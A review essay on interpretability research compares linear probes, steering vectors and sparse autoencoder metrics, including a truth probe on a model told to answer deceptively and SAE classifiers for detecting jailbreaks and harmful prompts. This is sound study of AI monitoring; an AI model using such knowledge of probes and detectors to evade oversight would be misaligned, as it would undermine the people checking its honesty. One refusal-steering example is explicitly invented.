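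Three models are very few for a claim about prediction, and these three differ in size and family as well as probe score. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so its effect could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's interval excludes −4.8, but Llama fell into repetitive loops in 13% of the conversations, with or without the removal. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, had an AUROC of 0.720 and would have been a useful test, but the researchers postponed testing it to stay within their budget.

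Across four kinds of hint, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between a probe's AUROC and the effect of steering in any of their three models. But their probes for these hints all scored between 0.61 and 0.70, so there was little variation in quality to compare. Hardly any of them would have met Aamir and Bin Adil's standard for a probe worth using.

### Taking a probe direction apart

Even when a probe's direction affects behavior, it can be hard to tell which parts of the direction are responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging statements as "True" or "False". Removing the probe's direction at one layer reversed 18.1% of its answers.

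They then used an SAE with 16,384 features to look for the features responsible. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the score of a probe with direction $w$ is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

An obvious approach is to choose the features whose directions align most closely with the probe's, meaning those with the largest $|w \cdot d_i|$. Tiwari and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing 16 features, and with choosing 16 at random.

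| Features removed | Answers reversed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score, including how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Near the probe's direction and also influential by gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most influential by gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The closest features had about a third of the full direction's effect. They changed the probe's score more than the features in the second row did but reversed only half as many answers. This is probably because closeness doesn't account for a feature's activation, $f_i$. A feature with $w \cdot d_i = 0.8$ and an average activation of 0.1 contributes 0.08 to the score, while one with $w \cdot d_i = 0.3$ and an average activation of 2 contributes 0.6.

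The title suggests that probes fail more broadly than the results show. The features in the top row were chosen only for how well they reproduced the probe's score, and they had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. The probe contained the information needed to find influential features, and the mistake was to rank them by geometry alone.

It is less clear that these features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features listed in the second row reversed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model didn't become more honest. The features may carry evidence that a statement is true, as Tiwari and colleagues believe, or they may partly make the model more likely to answer "True" whether or not the statement is true.

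### Why the best probe can be a weak steering vector

The best direction for a probe can differ from the best direction for steering, even when both are computed from the same activations. To separate two groups of activations, a probe should favor dimensions in which each group varies little, even if the groups are only slightly apart there. A steering vector has to move activations from one group toward the other, so the distance between the groups matters more than the variation within them.

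Suppose two groups have averages that differ by $(2, 1)$, and within each group the variance is 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{4}, \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.5, 4)$$

The probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second dimension, although the groups differ mostly in the first. If the groups are normally distributed, the probe has an AUROC of 0.94, while using the mean difference as a probe gives 0.81. But pushing an activation along the probe's direction moves it only 55% as far toward the other group as pushing it the same distance along the mean difference.

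In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, reported how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a series of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes the variation within the groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction adjusted for that variation, while a very large one gives the mean difference. For a fair comparison, each direction's effect was measured at the strength that caused the same KL divergence on unrelated text.

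For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. The best truth probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, while the best sentiment probe steered about equally well. Both effects are changes in the model's scores for given answers or words, so they don't show how the text it writes would change.

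For a third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker did let the models write answers. They divided trivia questions by whether any of a model's six answers was correct and built directions from the difference between the two groups. Then they counted how many more "I don't know" answers each direction produced on questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent.

| Model | Mean difference | Best probe | Random direction |
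|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 points | +32 points | +7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 points | +28 points | +9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 points | +18 points | +1 point |

In Qwen and Gemma, the probe direction steered almost as well as the mean-difference direction. The labels may have helped, because the model had already declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer. Both directions were therefore largely built from examples of the behavior they were meant to produce. A probe for whether the model is about to say it doesn't know is more closely tied to that behavior than a probe for truth is.

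### Vectors that steer where readouts find nothing

Steering can also work on tasks where the answer is not readable. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mostly found this pattern, despite expecting to find tasks where the answer was readable but steering failed. Nadaf used function vectors, which are the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Adding such a vector should make a model do the task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples.

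Nadaf read the answer from the unsteered model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer. A reading counts as a success if the right token is among the ten with the highest scores. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in each of six models and set a threshold of 10% accuracy for both steering and reading. Both methods met the threshold in 58 of the 72 cases, steering alone in 10, the logit lens alone in 3, and neither in 1. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 88.0% of the time with steering, but the logit lens found it at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

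Steering with a function vector can work even when the logit lens doesn't show the right answer, because the vector seems to carry an instruction, such as "name the capital", that later layers use to compute the answer. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly unrelated to any right answer. The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Steering counted as a success if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, usually five, while the logit lens was scored only on the next token. If the model writes "the city of Paris", for example, that counts as a success for steering but not for the logit lens.

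The logit lens also misses information stored in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Nadaf therefore trained a small neural network as a probe, with a control task to guard against the probe memorizing answers. The probe found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for example, it recovered a word's first letter 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the logit lens and 34.6% for the control. No readout worked in the other 5 cases.

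The control task showed that the network's high accuracy on the typical color of an object was misleading. Its accuracy was 82% to 88% in all six models, but 88% to 99% with shuffled labels. There are so few common colors that a list of ten nearly always includes the correct one.

### What a failed intervention leaves open

The simplest of several possible explanations for these cases is a weak probe. This fits Liu's detector of reasoning errors and perhaps the two directions that failed in Aamir and Bin Adil's study. It can't explain every case, because the probes for sex or gender in speech and for truthfulness were excellent and their directions still steered poorly. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness, the direction that made the better probe was less effective for steering.

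Correlated cues can explain Jayabahu's result, because the true value and the expected answer were identical on the ally trials. Cues in ordinary datasets rarely match this perfectly, but researchers can seldom rule out a weaker correlation. If a probe for a speaker's accent partly picks up microphone quality, steering along its direction changes the model's representation of both.

Redundancy is the explanation for failed removals with the best direct evidence, because Jiang retrained a probe and showed that the information was still there. Redundancy can also weaken steering, because changing one of several components that carry the same signal may not change the answer.

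An intervention can also have the wrong size or form. Liu's vectors were large enough to change many answers, and the same code did steer refusals, so neither a small intervention nor a programming error explains the failure. The form of the intervention is a more likely cause. Liu estimates that 88% of the direction for these errors overlaps with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the direction for the errors lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Fixed vectors produced no reliable gain, but a small trained network that computed a separate adjustment for each activation raised accuracy by a modest 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104.

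A failed steering attempt shows only that one particular change, at one layer and strength, didn't produce the intended behavior. The model may still use the information. In Liu's study, removing the direction did affect the answers, which suggests that the model uses it. Liu considers it equally possible that correct reasoning depends on the direction. The signal was barely readable before the model began to answer (54.4%, where chance is 50%), so it seems to build up as the reasoning goes wrong. A vector that is the same for every question and step may not be able to correct that, even if the model relies heavily on what the probe reads.

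Removing everything a linear probe can find about a property is a stronger test of whether the model uses it, provided that random removal does much less damage. If the model still performs well afterward, its later layers don't need the property in linear form. They may still use a nonlinear version, like the first letters that only Nadaf's neural network could detect.

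## Judging sparse autoencoder scores

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no labels to check them against, and nobody has a list of the features a language model actually uses. Researchers therefore judge SAEs by proxy metrics, and five kinds are common.

| Score | What researchers measure | Does it use the language model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How far the SAE's version of an activation lies from the original | No |
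| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's version replaces the original | Yes, averaged over all tokens |
| Automated explanation score | How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | No |
| Concept benchmark | Whether a few features capture a labeled concept | Rarely |
| Practical task | Whether the SAE helps with a job people want done, such as steering or flagging harmful requests | Depends on the task |

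The table is ordered from the training objective to practical use. This order only roughly tracks closeness to behavior, since explanation scores, unlike loss recovered, don't depend on the model's predictions.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, then uses $z$ to build an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

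The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values in $z$ to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active features low. For example, one SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, has 16,384 features, about 125 of which are active per token.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time, but the features would explain nothing.

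Reconstruction error also weights directions by how much they vary, which may have little to do with how much they affect the model's behavior. Suppose the topic of a text accounts for 99% of the variance in an activation, and a signal that determines whether the model refuses accounts for 1%. An SAE that reconstructs the topic perfectly but drops the refusal signal has an error of only 1% of the variance.

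Among similar SAEs, reconstruction error is a decent guide to how well the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues varied the SAE's size but kept the number of active features fixed, the model's loss varied regularly with reconstruction error. This relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. Kantamneni and Engels, who tested SAEs on many classification tasks, warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for practical uses.

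### How the baseline flatters loss recovered

To measure loss recovered, researchers run the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and see how much worse it predicts text. The loss is the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. They compare it with the model's normal loss and with its loss when zeros replace the activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

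If the model's normal loss is 2.0, zeros raise it to 12.0, and the SAE raises it to 2.2, the score is

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.2}{12.0 - 2.0} = 98\%$$

The score is high mainly because replacing the residual stream with zeros deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, so almost any approximation looks good by comparison. An SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%, although the model would typically give the actual next token 63% less probability than before. A milder baseline would lower both scores. If replacing the activation with its average gave a loss of 4.0, the first SAE would score 90% and the second 50%.

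Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, and it scored 98.2% against the zero baseline. They considered this score misleading and instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. The estimate was 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. Both figures can be right because a language model's loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training computation.

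The 10% figure is easier to interpret, but it also describes an average over tokens. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted may not behave like a model trained with a tenth of the computation, since it could lose some abilities and keep others. Rare behaviors barely affect either number. If an SAE removes a signal that matters for one token in 10,000, raising the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. In the example above, the score would fall by 0.005 percentage points.

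### Automated explanation scores

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model read texts on which a feature is active and write a description, such as "words about the sea". A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The explanation score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

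An explanation of a feature can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" got a high score because it included all the cases where the feature was active, and the scoring method put little weight on false positives. They expect this problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

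Averaging explanation scores over features can also mislead. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE in which most features each detect one pair of words, while a few unexplainable features are always active and do nearly all the reconstruction. This SAE would have an excellent average score, so they recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

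van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on the scoring procedure. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They also compared three SAEs for each language model.

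They tested four kinds of score. For simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature is on each token. For detection, it sorts whole passages by whether the feature is active in them. Fuzzing tests whether marked tokens fit the description, and purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations all belong to the described concept.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for each score, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and around 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next.

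| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

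For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten best in another draw from the same collection about as much as two random selections would, or less. Researchers who use these scores to pick features for steering or close study may therefore be choosing almost at random. Low agreement between different collections of texts is less worrying in principle, since a feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between two collections of general web text.

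The procedure accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. These shares are for the scores of single features, but SAEs are usually compared by their average score over many features. If a new draw typically moves a feature's score by 0.3, it moves the average of 250 features by only about 0.02.

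Averaging over features doesn't cancel out changes that shift all their scores together. The mean simulation score for the same Pythia SAE ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the texts. Two papers that used different texts could therefore report a sizable gap between equally good SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scoring model throughout, so they may have missed variation caused by the choice of scoring model.

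### The SAEBench audit

SAEBench is a widely used collection of SAE tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the six that are meant to measure an SAE's overall quality:

- **Sparse probing** finds the few features most informative about a label, such as a text's language, and trains a classifier on those features alone. It uses 5 datasets.
- **sae-probes** applies the same idea to 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.
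- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier for profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession. It measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other professions.
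- **Automated explanation** averages the explanation scores of 1,000 random features.
- **RAVEL** edits features to change one fact the model gives about something, such as a city's country, and checks whether other facts, such as its language, stay the same.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between runs is then noise in the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is an estimate from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

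$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

A smaller gap between two SAEs could easily be noise.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
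| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, intended changes only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes with five features is therefore too small to support a claim. For TPP with 50 features removed, the threshold is almost as large as the score. The low noise for automated explanation is compatible with van der Ben and colleagues' results, because Chanin averaged over 1,000 features and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

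By Chanin's formula, averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3\,s$ with three runs and $1.5\,s$ with five. The paper gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which don't follow from the formula. The thresholds come from one SAE, and the noise varied by up to a factor of two across the four SAEs Chanin tested.

They also cover only noise in the evaluation. Comparing SAE designs requires accounting for variation between training runs too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained each of its SAEs from five seeds and reported the spread. In one group, the standard deviation was 0.004 for sae-probes with one feature and 0.009 for RAVEL's overall score. When Chanin evaluated a single SAE repeatedly, both standard deviations were 0.001. The comparison is loose because the SAEs differ, but a threshold based only on evaluation noise is probably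 too low for claims about designs.

### Known features and training checkpoints

For the next test, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on activations from a synthetic model with 16,384 known feature directions. Each activation is the sum of a few of these directions plus a constant. One measure of true quality was the average alignment between each SAE feature and the known direction matched to it.

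Sparse probing tracked this measure reasonably well. On tasks about single features that the SAEs should have learned, the rank correlation was 0.70 when the probe used one SAE feature, 0.76 when it used four and 0.49 when it used sixteen. Probing was poor at distinguishing between SAEs with high scores. With sixteen features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

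TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 features removed. SCR's correlation looked acceptable at that setting (0.65) but fell to −0.15 with 100 features removed and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't run automated explanation or RAVEL on this data because the synthetic features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit.

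In the last test, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. SCR also fell at its standard setting for two of the four SAEs. This test assumes that features keep improving during training, which might not hold for every SAE, but TPP and SCR also did badly on the synthetic data, which doesn't require that assumption. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

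sae-probes did best overall. The differences it found between the four SAEs were 5 to 7 times as large as its fluctuations from checkpoint to checkpoint, compared with 1.8 times for automated explanation. But these four SAEs differed a lot, and researchers more often compare small changes to one design. Chanin therefore also trained four close variants from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants: four based on reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five features, and RAVEL's overall score. On several others, including sparse probing with one feature, each training seed produced a different winner.

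### Why a repeatable score can be wrong

A score that counted an SAE's features would be the same on every run and would always separate a large SAE from a small one. It would pass any test of repeatability without measuring quality, which is why Chanin needed synthetic data as well as repeated runs.

In another experiment, Chanin showed the problem in a real SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each feature was active at the right times but wrote some other feature's direction. Steering with the feature for French would then add an unrelated direction. The table uses a smaller version of the benchmark to compare the original SAE with the shuffled one and with a random SAE that has the same number of active features.

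| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

sae-probes, the best test in the audit, didn't detect the damage, because it uses only the encoder. SCR and TPP did detect it, although they failed elsewhere. The random SAE's scores are also worth noting. Without that comparison, an accuracy of 0.745 could look like evidence that an SAE had learned something.

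*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller gap between trained SAEs and random baselines. The baselines kept some parts frozen at random values and trained the rest, and they scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard metrics. In a separate test on synthetic data, SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

The audit is about feature quality, which Chanin uses to mean how well features align with meaningful directions in the activations. Of the six tests, only RAVEL checks whether editing a feature changes what the language model predicts, and none scores a written answer.

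### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected SAEs to have an advantage on new kinds of prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that reads the whole activation.

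They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous prompt in capitals. All the activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

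The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored only 0.0018 AUROC lower than probes on the original activations when tested on prompts like the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. An SAE can therefore appear to preserve nearly all the information about a concept on familiar prompts but lose more of it on new ones.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the researchers noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. Fixing the data probably also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison may understate what the SAEs contributed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws with simpler methods too. They also tested SAE classifiers under difficult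 conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE classifiers did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in each condition.

Sam Marks, who had worked on earlier applications of SAEs, objected that classification is a poor test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, because classifiers that use only a few concepts may not generalize better than others. Smith and colleagues partly agree. They write that they are no longer sure an ideal SAE should win, and that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They lowered the priority of basic SAE research because of several disappointing results, including the one on classification.

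Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by removing a gender feature from a classifier when they have no data that separates gender from profession. He and his colleagues had done this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

Detecting harmful intent is a practical task, but it doesn't test the model's behavior, because a prompt counts as harmful whether or not the model complies.

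### Steering with SAE features

Steering tests measure behavior more directly, because researchers can score what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models. The concepts came from automatically generated labels for Gemma Scope features.

For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

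$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero in any category makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by just repeating "Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half. They also measured how well each method detected the concepts in labeled texts.

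| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

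Comparing the two SAE rows directly tests whether a better detection score leads to better steering. Choosing features by how well they detect the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the weakest steering methods, and the truth probes also detected well but steered poorly.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which often describe specific words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label fails the test even if it steers the model well toward something else.

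In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this possibility by labeling features with tags that people had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They kept tags that appeared at least 50 times, dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and selected the 50 best feature-tag matches. Then they ran AxBench's steering test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

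On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored around 0.6 on that model. SAE features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in the original test. Prompting remained better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested random features with their original automatic labels and got scores close to the old ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from an easier setup.

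Better labels are only part of the explanation. AxBench drew its concepts from the SAE's own list, including awkward ones, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches to popular topics such as baseball. Prompting also scored higher on the popular topics, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that researchers can find some SAE features that steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may still find no good feature for it.

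The two studies also differ on whether features that detect a concept well are better for steering. In AxBench, choosing the features that best detected a concept didn't improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen only for when they were active steered nearly as well as features chosen with an added check on their likely effect. The quality of the examples could explain the difference, since Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to human tags across many posts, while Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept that a language model had helped write. Errors by the judge could also explain it, since Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly included the concept but received zero points for it.

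Other positive results involve narrow tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites an experiment in which, when labeled data was scarce, removing SAE features worked better than other methods at preventing a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns in code). Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

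## How to check a proxy against behavior

To find out whether a proxy tracks behavior in a particular experiment, a researcher has to measure both on the same prompts. This takes six steps:

1. State the claim in terms of what the model writes or does.
2. Have the model write full answers to a sample of prompts, and label each answer for the behavior.
3. Compare the proxy with the labels prompt by prompt.
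4. Repeat the comparison with the intervention applied.
5. Repeat it on new prompts.
6. Report the noise and the cases where the proxy and the labels disagree.

A proxy can pass any one of these steps and still fail the next.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. A researcher has a steering vector that should make a chat model refuse fewer harmless requests. The test set is 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model usually refuses with "I can't" or "I'm sorry", so the proxy counts a refusal whenever "I" has a probability above 50% as the first token of the answer. The model also writes a full answer to each request, and people label each answer as a refusal or not.

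| | Proxy and text both show a refusal | Only the proxy does | Only the text does | Neither does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95% |
| After steering | 18 | 2 | 52 | 128 | 73% |

Before steering, the refusal rate is 50% by both the proxy and the text, and the two agree on 95% of the prompts. That level of agreement doesn't hold after steering, when the refusal rate is 10% by the proxy and 35% by the text. A paper that relied on the proxy would report a 40-point drop in refusals, but refusals in the text fell by only 15 points.

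### Stating the claim and labeling the answers

Researchers should define the behavior they are measuring before they look at the results, because the definition can change the result. To test whether a vector reduces refusals, for example, they have to decide how to label an answer that gives half of the information and declines the rest. Aamir and Bin Adil studied models that give up correct trivia answers after an objection, and compared emotional objections with simple ones such as "Are you certain about that?" Qwen2.5 1.5B switched to a wrong answer on 15 questions only after the emotional objection, and on 37 only after the simple one. When the count also included answers that the model withdrew without giving another, emotional objections appeared to do more damage, by a ratio of 1.47, though this reversal could be chance (p = 0.079).

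Labels can be inaccurate even when the definition is clear. Aamir and Bin Adil used a judge model to label conversations, and one of them relabeled 200 without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 81% of the conversations. They disagreed on 30.6% of those with simple objections but only 11.8% of those where the user cited an authority. This difference might be chance in a sample of 200, but a judge that makes more errors in one condition than another can create or hide an effect. The 200 conversations came from two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the check didn't cover the 7-billion-parameter model used for the paper's main causal result.

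### Comparing prompt by prompt

Matching averages are weak evidence that a proxy works. In the invented example, the proxy and the text would both show 50% refusal even if the proxy flagged as refusals exactly the 100 requests that the model answered. Habibi and colleagues' refusal proxy matched the refusal rate on average but was much less accurate on individual prompts.

The percentage of prompts on which the two agree can be misleading too. If a model refuses only 5% of requests, a proxy that never shows a refusal agrees with the text 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

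$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two unrelated measures with the same refusal rates would have. Before steering, $p_e$ is 50% and kappa is 0.90. After steering, $p_e$ is 62%, so the observed agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.29.

### Repeating the comparison under the intervention

An intervention can break the link between a proxy and the behavior it is meant to track. Suppose the researcher reads the 52 steered answers that refuse in the text but that the proxy doesn't count as refusals. In 40 of them, the model now begins with "Unfortunately". In the other 12, it begins to help and then declines. The vector has mostly changed how the model opens a refusal. Using the proxy alone, the researcher couldn't tell this from a change in whether the model refuses.

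A proxy should also be compared with behavior at the intervention strength the paper uses, because metrics that agree at one strength can differ at another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a small image classifier with simplified versions of it while swapping some of their internal values between images. One metric was how often the two networks gave the same answer, and another was based on KL divergence. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, the metrics gave similar results. At 50%, they gave clearly different scores for the same pair of networks, 0.674 for matching answers and 0.578 for KL.

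Some experiments appear to test an intervention but never run the rest of the model. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) changed stored activations at each layer and read the result with a probe at the same layer. The paper states that this doesn't show where steering works, because no later layers were run. It also generated text with steering at one layer, but only the steered models ran at reduced numerical precision, so the comparison can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of precision.

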